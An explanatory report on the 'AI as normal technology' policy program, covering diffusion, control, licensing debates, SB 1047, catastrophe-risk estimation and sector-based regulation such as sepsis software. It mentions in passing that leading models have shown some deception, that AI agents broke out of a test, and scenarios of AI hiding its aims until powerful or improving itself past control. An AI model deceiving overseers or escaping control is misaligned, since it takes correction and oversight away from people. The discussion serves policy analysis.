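# The Policy Program of AI as a Normal Technology

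## What the view claims and how a policy program grew out of it

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence is a powerful tool, that its effects will unfold over decades as electricity's did, and that people can control it by familiar means. The name comes from an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. The view led to a policy program, which holds that governments should regulate the uses of AI, gather evidence about its harms, prepare society to absorb shocks and help useful applications spread. It also holds that they should not license or pause the development of frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Narayanan and Kapoor changed part of the program in September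 2026, after AI agents had broken out of a test, but most of it still rests on the reasoning of the 2025 essay.

### What "normal" means

In calling AI a "normal technology", Narayanan and Kapoor describe present-day AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and prescribe that people treat it as one. Many readers accept the description but doubt the prediction. The prediction is Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of the median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it. They leave out military AI and decline to guess what lies beyond the world of "advanced AI" that they sketch, much as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for computers.

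Electricity and the internet also count as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean minor. Enough readers missed this that Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world. They kept "normal" to contrast their view with that of people who treat AI as an exception to everything known about technology. They also argue that a normal technology need not be predictable. Most observers did not expect flattering chatbots to harm users, and the AI-driven election manipulation that many had forecast did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers have to react quickly to effects nobody foresaw, and that this is harder than acting on a forecast.

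### From invention to diffusion

The prediction of slow change rests on the view that AI affects the economy only after several stages, each with its own limit on speed. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or a firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, often along with changes to jobs, laws and habits. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think the argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily quickly.

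Safety sets the tightest limit on how quickly AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, including criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on simple statistical models that had been around for decades. Complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool to warn of sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the model was in effect given the answer during testing. The medical study that reported the failure calls the tool "widely implemented" in its title, which means that hospitals had adopted it at scale before outsiders checked it. Adopters are not always cautious enough on their own, so regulation has to require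 some caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.

Organizations adopt new technology slowly even where nobody's life is at stake. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, and they then had to change how they hired, trained and supervised people. Much of the knowledge within a firm is also unwritten, so an AI system cannot learn it by reading documents, and privacy rules limit what firms will share with an AI company.

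Learning by trial and error is also slow when mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar process, but it took more than two decades because developers could not safely let the cars practise at full scale on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust test scores for a related reason. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, at which language models excel, and the hard parts of a lawyer's work can't be graded against an answer key.

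The two authors say openly that all this is reasoning by analogy. They assume that the patterns of earlier technologies carry over to AI unless specific evidence shows otherwise. How fast AI is spreading can be measured, and the measurements could contradict their view.

### Staying in control

Loss of control means AI systems acting outside the limits that their developers or users set, in the extreme case without people being able to regain control. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor break this fear into two steps: rising capability gives AI systems power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings, and that power leads to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, doubt that anyone can block the first step. They put their hopes in alignment, the effort to build systems that do not act against human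 interests even when powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would block the first step and rely much less on alignment.

The proposed methods of control are mostly established ones from engineering and computer security: audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and the rule of "least privilege", under which each component gets only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market pressure to help, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth buying. They also expect organizations to hand over important decisions only after a system has proved itself on lesser ones. An obvious worry is that a system might behave well until it has power and then stop. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, and they treat it as an engineering problem to work on during development and throughout use.

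Their confidence depends on AI not becoming vastly more capable than people who have AI to help them. As tests of this condition, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They write that AI would be much easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded, so a clear failure of the second prediction would damage the view.

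AI 2027, a scenario published in the same month as the essay, predicts instead that AI systems will take over AI research within a few years. The number and speed of human scientists would then no longer limit progress. Each generation of models would help build a better one, and superintelligence would follow within years, long before institutions could adapt. If that is right, the slow spread of AI through hospitals and law firms matters little, because the decisive events take place inside a few companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, has a record that makes the view hard to dismiss. In 2021 he published predictions for the years to 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical ones "eerily accurate". They add that his predictions about social effects were mostly wrong in direction, as he has conceded. On self-improving AI, Narayanan and Kapoor respond that many limits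 on a system's power lie outside the system, so a better design does not remove them.

### Two arguments that readers merge

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan separated two claims that many readers had taken as one. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their account of jobs and rejected their account of danger. They replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

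The claim about jobs rests on diffusion. AI cannot displace an occupation until somebody builds the product, firms reorganize their work around it and regulators allow it. The claim that society can manage misuse rests on the offense-defense balance, which is whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what society can do to shift that balance. Diffusion does not support this second claim, because a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network need not wait for an organization to adopt anything. Kapoor and Narayanan think the balance in computer security can favor defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed humans for years, and although anyone can download them, defenders made them a standard tool. They acknowledge that such transitions are painful. In the internet's early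 years, 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline, and AI may upset the balance again, with schools, hospitals and power grids the most exposed.

Separating the claims shows that some common inferences are invalid. For example, low unemployment is not evidence that AI cannot help a terrorist, and a wave of AI-assisted break-ins would not show that office jobs are about to disappear.

The two claims are also in tension, because most defenders are organizations and face the same limits on diffusion. A small hospital needs money, staff and new routines before it can use AI to repair its systems, while an attacker needs none of these. The same slow diffusion that is reassuring about employment therefore weakens defense. A program built on both claims cannot leave defenders to adopt AI at their own pace, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say these defenses will require investment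 and planning.

### From the licensing debate to SB 1047

Parts of the program are older than the essay. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress to regulate his industry at a hearing on 16 May 2023 (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he urged the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. In person he went further and called for a new agency that could revoke licenses, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had already published a letter asking for a six-month pause on training models bigger than GPT-4.

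On 10 June, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) responded in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing rule, so enforcing it would require monitoring data centers, more intrusively as training got cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best openly available language models, cost under a million dollars to train. That estimate is on the low side, since 384 chips for 60 days would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the hourly cloud prices they list, though bulk buyers pay less. They argued that licensing would at most "buy a few years of time". It would also concentrate the market, and when thousands of applications depend on the same model, a flaw in that model affects all of them.

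Some of the positive proposals date from the same year. Later that June the two men called on AI companies to publish transparency reports in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. In November *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), warned that a single AI regulator could duplicate or contradict agencies that already had authority over parts of the field. It favored outside audits and adverse event reporting, under which the government learns of harmful incidents as they occur. The 2025 program allows for both and favors several regulators over one.

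In 2024 the argument moved to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them. A company can cut off a customer who misuses its closed model, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked about marginal risk, meaning the risk such models add beyond that from closed models and existing tools like web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, from disinformation to bioweapons, and found that past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk in most of them. This lack of evidence does not show that the risk is small. The 25 authors included staff of Meta and Hugging Face, companies that release or host open models.

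A month later, in *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that defenses belong mainly outside the model, which is the principle behind regulating use. Their example was phishing. The text of a phishing email can be ordinary, because the harmful part is the attachment or web page, which the model writing the message has no access to. A model could refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write emails, so the main defenses are tools such as spam filters and blocklists. They allowed exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also admitted that defenses outside the model push costs onto everyone else, and that the law has no tool to make developers pay their share. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objected to the blanket rule on the grounds that some safeguards make sense inside the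 model and others outside it, and that the skill is in choosing between them. Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted part of this objection by allowing exceptions.

The dispute then reached California's legislature, where both chambers easily passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost at least $100 million to train. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), the bill would have made developers liable for catastrophic harms and required them to disclose how they prevent such harms and when they would shut a model down. A state board would have overseen developers. Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers supported the bill, while Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). OpenAI's chief executive had asked for federal licenses sixteen months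 before Newsom vetoed the bill.

Google, Mozilla (where Kapoor is now a senior fellow) and eight House Democrats from California also opposed SB 1047. Mozilla's president told Roll Call that a developer who had done the proper safety tests could still be liable for what someone else did with the model. A coalition letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), complained that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse", which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in March. Most of its signatories were industry and free-market groups. Narayanan and Kapoor later granted that some of the opposition came from self-interested companies, but said that the scholars and progress advocates who opposed the bill mostly objected to a state restricting freedom on premises they did not share. This is their impression of the people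 they dealt with, and they cite no survey.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was deployed in a high-risk setting. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, responded that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

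### The parts of the program

The 2025 essay gathered these positions together as policy implications of its view, not as a complete framework for governing AI. It recommends that governments rely on sector regulators and rules about use, fund research on risks, require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, collect incident reports, and protect whistleblowers and independent researchers. Its main defense against catastrophe is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures ranging from early warning systems and better computer security to a free press. The essay is more cautious in recommending competition among developers and the release of open models, because both would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. To spread the benefits of AI, it recommends that governments train workers, open up public data,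 clarify laws whose uncertainty slows adoption, and strengthen the safety net for people who lose by automation. It rejects nonproliferation policies, such as licenses and bans on open weights, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. It also recommends that governments stay ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes.

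## Choosing policies when experts disagree about catastrophe

Governments have to set AI policy before anyone knows whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they doubt that experts will ever agree on the risk of catastrophe, because the camps differ in how they weigh evidence as well as in what they conclude. They therefore propose a way to choose policies while the disagreement lasts. It rules out cost-benefit calculations that use a probability of catastrophe, as well as compromise between the camps.

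### Why they reject compromise

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that compromise can fail in AI policy because some measures reduce one danger but increase another. If superintelligence is coming, it makes sense to limit powerful AI to a few organizations that governments can monitor. If AI is a normal technology, the main dangers come from people who use it for their own ends, and concentrating it gives some of them more power. Open models spread power and help defenders, but nobody could withdraw one that turned out to be uncontrollable. A compromise such as a weak licensing rule might therefore concentrate the market without containing dangerous AI.

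Many policies involve no such conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor think transparency helps in either case, and they call compromise "healthy" in research funding. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes ordinary standards, audits and liability for most uses of AI, and separate measures, such as capability thresholds, staged deployment and kill switches, for extreme ones. Most of these can coexist with a competitive market. The argument against compromise applies mainly to measures that limit who may have powerful AI.

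In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, calls the dilemma between concentrating power and risking loss of control a strawman, because it does not want to ban open models while leaving big companies alone. It would restrict the big companies, or have countries agree to slow down together, which it thinks would reduce both risks. This is a good answer as long as only the leading companies have dangerous models. But Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that open models are only months behind. If so, restrictions on the leading companies would soon have to cover open models too, and the dilemma would return.

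### Where the probabilities come from

Expected-value reasoning means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each policy and picking the policy with the highest total. Using it here requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has an estimate good enough to use. They know of only three ways to justify such an estimate to a skeptic.

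One way to estimate a risk is induction from similar past events. Car insurers do this well, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past accidents they use. There are no similar events for human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but only for today's systems.

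Another way to estimate the risk is to deduce it from a model of how the event would happen. Astronomers can do this for giant asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size and have thousands of small impacts to extrapolate from. The nearest equivalent for AI is to guess how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind this comparison far shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates, and they point out that the method doesn't address loss of control.

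That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among "superforecasters", people with training and a strong record in forecasting, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures too small to see on the published graph.

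A good track record doesn't show whose estimates of rare catastrophes to trust, as Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the two answer different questions, telling them apart from their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. If they answer the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, but that is still far more than anyone will ever answer about rare events.

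Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and one popular scoring rule infinitely penalizes a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. They leave aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low because, they argue, whoever wants to restrict freedom has to prove the case. This argument about the burden of proof gives no information about the size of the risk.

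### An example with invented figures

People use estimates like these in political arguments. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, demands licenses for frontier AI, citing Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that "things go really, really badly". The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* mentions an Anthropic engineer who puts the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade above 10%.

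Suppose a licensing law would cost society $100 billion and would completely prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise cost $10 trillion. Both amounts are invented. The law is worth its cost if the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by $10 trillion exceeds $100 billion, so the break-even probability is 1%.

| Probability of catastrophe without the law | Expected loss prevented | Net benefit of the law | Recommendation |
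|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | −$99 billion | Reject |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | −$90 billion | Reject |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | $38 billion | −$62 billion | Reject |
| 1% | $100 billion | $0 | Break-even |
| 3% (median AI expert) | $300 billion | +$200 billion | Adopt |
| 10% | $1 trillion | +$900 billion | Adopt |

The recommendation flips between the two medians from the tournament, so the choice of whom to ask decides the policy.

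The other inputs matter as much. If the law removed only half the risk, the break-even probability would rise to 2%. If the law increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation might, no probability would justify it. If the loss were $1,000 trillion, the break-even probability would fall to 0.01%. Some people include in the loss all the future human lives that extinction would prevent, which makes it so large that almost any probability would justify the law. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God.

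Averaging the estimates does not solve the problem. Someone who gives equal weight to 0.01% and 10% gets an average of about 5% and adopts the law, even though half the weight is on an estimate far below the break-even point. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry by Bates, gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. A defender of expected value would reply that the average is the right number to use and that the high estimates ought to count. That reply is sound if the high estimates have a sound basis, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

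### Pluralism, robustness and justification

They ask policymakers to follow three principles in place of the calculation. Value pluralism means preferring policies that people with very different values can accept. Robustness means preferring policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. Public justification means that a government must be able to defend any limit on freedom to the people it affects, and must not base that limit on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

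Under the justification principle, Narayanan and Kapoor think a government owes a much stronger explanation for requiring a license to build a model than for funding better defenses against AI-assisted attacks. Funding defenses spends public money on something that may prove unnecessary, while licensing stops people from doing something because of a risk that many of them do not believe in. They also think cost-benefit analysis cannot quantify a government's failure to give that explanation.

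Most of the program's own measures pass the robustness test. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and describe three of them as "no regret", because they would help whatever AI becomes. In the blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens calls their view of AI "deeply wrong" but thinks their policy conclusions may be correct, partly because it is more important not to slow down defense if AI is abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the fourth group, which includes open model releases and more competition, does not pass the test, and they recommend it only with caution.

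The justification principle has its own problems. The AI Futures Project asks whether the program's concern about AI entrenching discrimination would satisfy the principle, since beliefs about discrimination are also controversial. The principle also protects people from restrictions by the state but not from risks that companies impose on them. Someone who expects a catastrophe could reasonably reject a policy that lets a company expose them to it. The law does forbid some risky conduct, such as drunk driving, before it hurts anyone, but nearly everybody accepts the evidence on drunk driving, unlike the evidence on AI catastrophe. Whether the state may restrict AI on similar grounds therefore depends largely on how persuasive the evidence must be.

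### What makes an intervention extraordinary

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan set out a scale for how much justification a measure needs. They were replying to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, whom they read as supporting "extraordinary" regulation without defining it. Their own definition, in the second Knight First Amendment Institute essay, uses three factors:

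- **Precaution.** The measure restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate, without evidence that the harm has occurred. This counts for more when a less restrictive alternative exists.
- **Burden on others.** The measure limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals misuse.
- **Bypassing normal lawmaking.** The government acts through emergency declarations or executive orders.

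A measure can count as extraordinary without meeting all three criteria, but the more it meets, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan do not rule out precaution altogether.

They rate only two of the measures below, chip export controls and voluntary evaluations, and give each an overall rating. The entries in the three middle columns are this report's, based on their definitions.

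| Measure | Precautionary? | Burdens others? | Bypasses lawmaking? | Kapoor and Narayanan's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Yes | Yes, chip makers and ordinary buyers | Partly: officials write the rules under powers from Congress | "Modest" intervention |
| Voluntary pre-release evaluation | Yes | Slightly, since companies can decline | Yes, if it rests on an executive order | "Relatively low" on the scale |
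| Release licenses | Yes | Yes, developers and their customers | Not if a legislature passes them | Opposed, no rating |
| Open-weight bans | Yes | Yes, developers, researchers and users | Not if a legislature passes them | Opposed, no rating |
| Mandatory DNA-synthesis screening | Yes | Yes, DNA suppliers and their customers | Not if a legislature passes it | They favor better screening but do not say it should be mandatory |

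In DNA-synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check what customers request, so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus. A law requiring screening would meet the same two factors as a release license passed by Congress, but it would impose a lighter burden. Screening adds a check at one step in making a biological weapon and barely affects honest customers, whereas a license lets officials decide whether a general-purpose model is available at all. Kapoor and Narayanan describe their scale as a spectrum, which leaves room for this distinction, but they don't explain how to weigh a heavy burden against a light one.

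The rating of export controls shows the same gap. "AI as a Normal Technology" calls the controls modest because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods, but familiarity is not one of the test's three factors. A government using the test would need to add the severity of the burden, and probably the likelihood that the measure works.

The category some proposals belong to depends on their details. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that developers share new models with a US standards body 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. This would be close to voluntary evaluation if the body could only examine the models and warn people, but it would be a licensing requirement if the body could block a launch.

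A measure's rating can also change as harm occurs. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* describes a 2026 cyberattack, apparently carried out with help from AI, that forced Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. A restriction aimed at preventing such attacks would be less precautionary now than it would have been a year earlier, but the attack would do little to justify a restriction aimed at preventing human extinction.

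Kapoor and Narayanan support a high bar for restrictions with examples from US history. In the 1990s the government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also mention a counterexample, in which terrorism with dynamite led to a lasting expansion of government surveillance that the public accepted. The examples show that a restriction can block something valuable, but not how often this happens.

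### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor treat catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes disaster by acting against the intent of its developers or users, as the most speculative risk they discuss. They call a risk speculative when its true value may be zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on a collision course or not, and the 2% reflected imprecise measurements. Later observations resolved the uncertainty.

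Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the asteroid risk with the risk of nuclear war. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war at 10% over the next decade, most of the uncertainty is stochastic, meaning that it comes from events that haven't happened yet, and more observation today is unlikely to remove it. They argue that misalignment risk is like the asteroid risk because the scenarios depend on assumptions that researchers can examine. In one famous scenario, an AI system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to do so. A system that takes orders so absurdly literally would first have to succeed at the less important jobs on which they expect organizations to test it.

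The AI Futures Project interprets the category as a way of setting the risk aside, though its members acknowledge that this is their interpretation. This criticism is too strong if it means that Narayanan and Kapoor want the subject ignored. They call for more research on AI risks, and in Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan listed existential threats among "valid things to worry about". But the category does support their view that restrictions should wait.

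One objection from the AI Futures Project is that the distinction is incoherent, because forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, and two teams of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Facts known only inside a government, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan soon, could also settle much of that uncertainty. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is the harder case but considers the difference one of degree. This is a good argument against a sharp line between the two kinds of risk, but the difference in degree still matters for policy. The nuclear range of 16% to 40% is entirely on one side of most break-even points, whereas the AI experts' range of 0.25% to 12% includes the example's break-even point of 1%.

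The AI Futures Project also argues that waiting for speculation to become certainty is dangerous. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps on the coronavirus. One extrapolated from its growth in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, while the other relied on the fact that most of the world changes slowly most of the time. Acting on the extrapolation would have been right, even though it rested on unproven assumptions. The group admits that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing, but it objects to treating deep uncertainty as evidence of safety. However, the case for extrapolation was stronger for the coronavirus than it is for AI, because there had been earlier pandemics.

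Waiting was reasonable in the asteroid case because astronomers knew the date of the possible impact, had seven years to prepare and needed only better measurements. Nobody knows when an AI catastrophe might happen, or whether research would give an answer before it did. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that by the time concrete evidence appears "it may be too late".

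For that reason the AI Futures Project wants preparation to begin before the danger is immediate. Its members expect AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, but they argue that acting early would make sense even if the crisis were several decades away. They cite antibiotic resistance and housing shortages, problems that people now wish earlier generations had tackled sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to act early, since resilience means building defenses before harm occurs. The two sides disagree about preparations that would help only if superintelligence arrives. The AI Futures Project regards Narayanan and Kapoor as "75% allies", and both sides support transparency rules, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

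### Whether the program can do without probabilities

A government can choose "no regret" policies even when experts disagree about the risk of catastrophe. If incident reporting is worth having whether that risk is 0.01% or 10%, the government doesn't need to settle on an estimate before adopting it.

Restrictions are a harder case. A government that accepts the example's stated costs and effects but rejects the licensing law acts as though the probability of catastrophe were below 1%, even if it never states an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid this implication by arguing either that the loss of freedom can't be converted into dollars or that restrictions make catastrophe more likely. The first argument removes the break-even point but leaves open how large a danger would justify the loss. They made the second in 2024, when they said that restricting AI development was "likely to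 increase" existential risk. That is also a judgment of probability, about the effect of a policy, and uncertainty about AI weakens it just as it weakens the case for restrictions.

Other parts of their work also rely on unstated probabilities. They describe normal AI as the median outcome, which leaves the probability of extreme outcomes unspecified. Someone could expect AI to be normal and still see a 10% chance of catastrophe, and in the example that person would adopt the law. Their cautious support for open models also makes sense only if they consider an uncontrollable superintelligence fairly unlikely, because they accept that open models would make one harder to contain. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the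 label, which implies a figure near 0.015%. They were commenting on the word "techno-optimist" rather than on a policy, but the remark suggests that they have a rough magnitude in mind.

Their objection to published estimates still holds despite this criticism, since an implicit guess is no better founded than an explicit one. But other people can check explicit guesses. Hickman (2024), who works at Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that stated forecasts make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately. The thought experiment about the two forecasters shows that this cannot work for extinction, but it can work for nearer events, and Narayanan and Kapoor endorse forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects. A government could therefore publish the break-even probability on which a decision depends, explain why it believes the risk is higher or lower,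 and name the nearer events that would change its mind.

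## Regulating AI by sector and by use

Under the program, most AI regulation would consist of rules about what people do with AI, such as diagnosing patients or running driverless taxis. The agencies that already oversee those activities would enforce the rules. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for this approach without laying out a procedure, but their examples imply one:

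1. Identify the use. "Software that warns nurses about sepsis" is a use, while "health care AI" is too broad to regulate sensibly.
2. Find the law and the regulator that already cover it. Most high-risk sectors have heavy regulation that applies whether or not anyone uses AI.
3. Fill the gap, if there is one. After the Flash Crash of 2010, to which automated trading may have contributed, regulators added circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.
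4. Place each duty on whoever controls the part of the context that the duty concerns.

### Why the rules follow the use

A model often lacks the context that determines whether a request is harmful. For example, the same persuasive email could be used for marketing or phishing. A criminal can also split an attack into requests that look harmless individually, then combine the results with their own code. Accidents depend on context too, since a risk score that works well in one hospital can mislead staff in another with sicker patients. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want risks controlled as close to the point of use as possible, preferably by the hospital or application developer rather than the model developer or the government.

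Narayanan and Kapoor's favorite example is self-driving cars. Several federal, state and local regulators set standards and gathered evidence, and companies knew they could lose their licenses. Cruise lost its license and fell behind Waymo, which had a better safety record. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of the difference in commercial success, though they are comparing only four companies. The program is compatible with a license to run driverless taxis, because that covers a use, but it opposes requiring a license to train a large model.

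Regulation by use works best where harm is visible and investigators can trace its cause. When a car crashes, they can usually find out whether the product was at fault. "AI as a Normal Technology" gives social media as its example of regulatory failure. Researchers still disagree about which harms come from recommendation algorithms, and regulators have been slow to act.

### A sepsis alarm, step by step

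Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages organs and kills quickly. Epic released its model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model missed two thirds of cases and used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12% of patients who set off an alert had sepsis, so staff had to check eight people to find one case. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of the model's predictions for 77,000 adults. The model appeared accurate when researchers counted predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, but by then clinicians already suspected it.

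Narayanan and Kapoor blame the failure of Epic's sepsis model on its complexity. But *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version was a penalized logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method. The problem was more with the inputs and how Epic had tested the model. This helps the case for regulating by use, since a rule aimed only at large or sophisticated models would not have covered this one.

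The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the obvious regulator for an alarm that warns clinicians of an emergency. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must meet four conditions, including that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), shows how finely a regulator can distinguish between uses. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and test results can avoid enforcement of the device rules. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device. The FDA reasons that people rely too heavily on automated suggestions, especially when they have no time to check them. It lists sepsis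 alarms as devices for the same reason.

The law therefore covered sepsis alarms, but the FDA applied it late. It made clear only in 2022 that software giving a risk score should count as a device. The agency later authorized its first AI tool for sepsis, made by Prenosis, and MedTech Dive reported that hospitals were already using such tools without FDA review. Epic released its original model in 2018 and a new version in 2022, both before the FDA had authorized any such tool. The original model's failure is thus evidence of a gap in enforcement, but little evidence of how well device review works.

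Review has since become routine, though slow. Bayesian Health applied for clearance of a sepsis tool in March 2025 and received it in April 2026, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) record. The company used the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Most AI devices go through the 510(k) pathway. The FDA's list contained 1,614 AI devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Of these, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through a pathway for new kinds of lower-risk device, and only 21 through the strictest pathway, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Radiology accounts for 1,230. The FDA finds the devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so it warns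 that the list is "not a comprehensive resource", according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List*.

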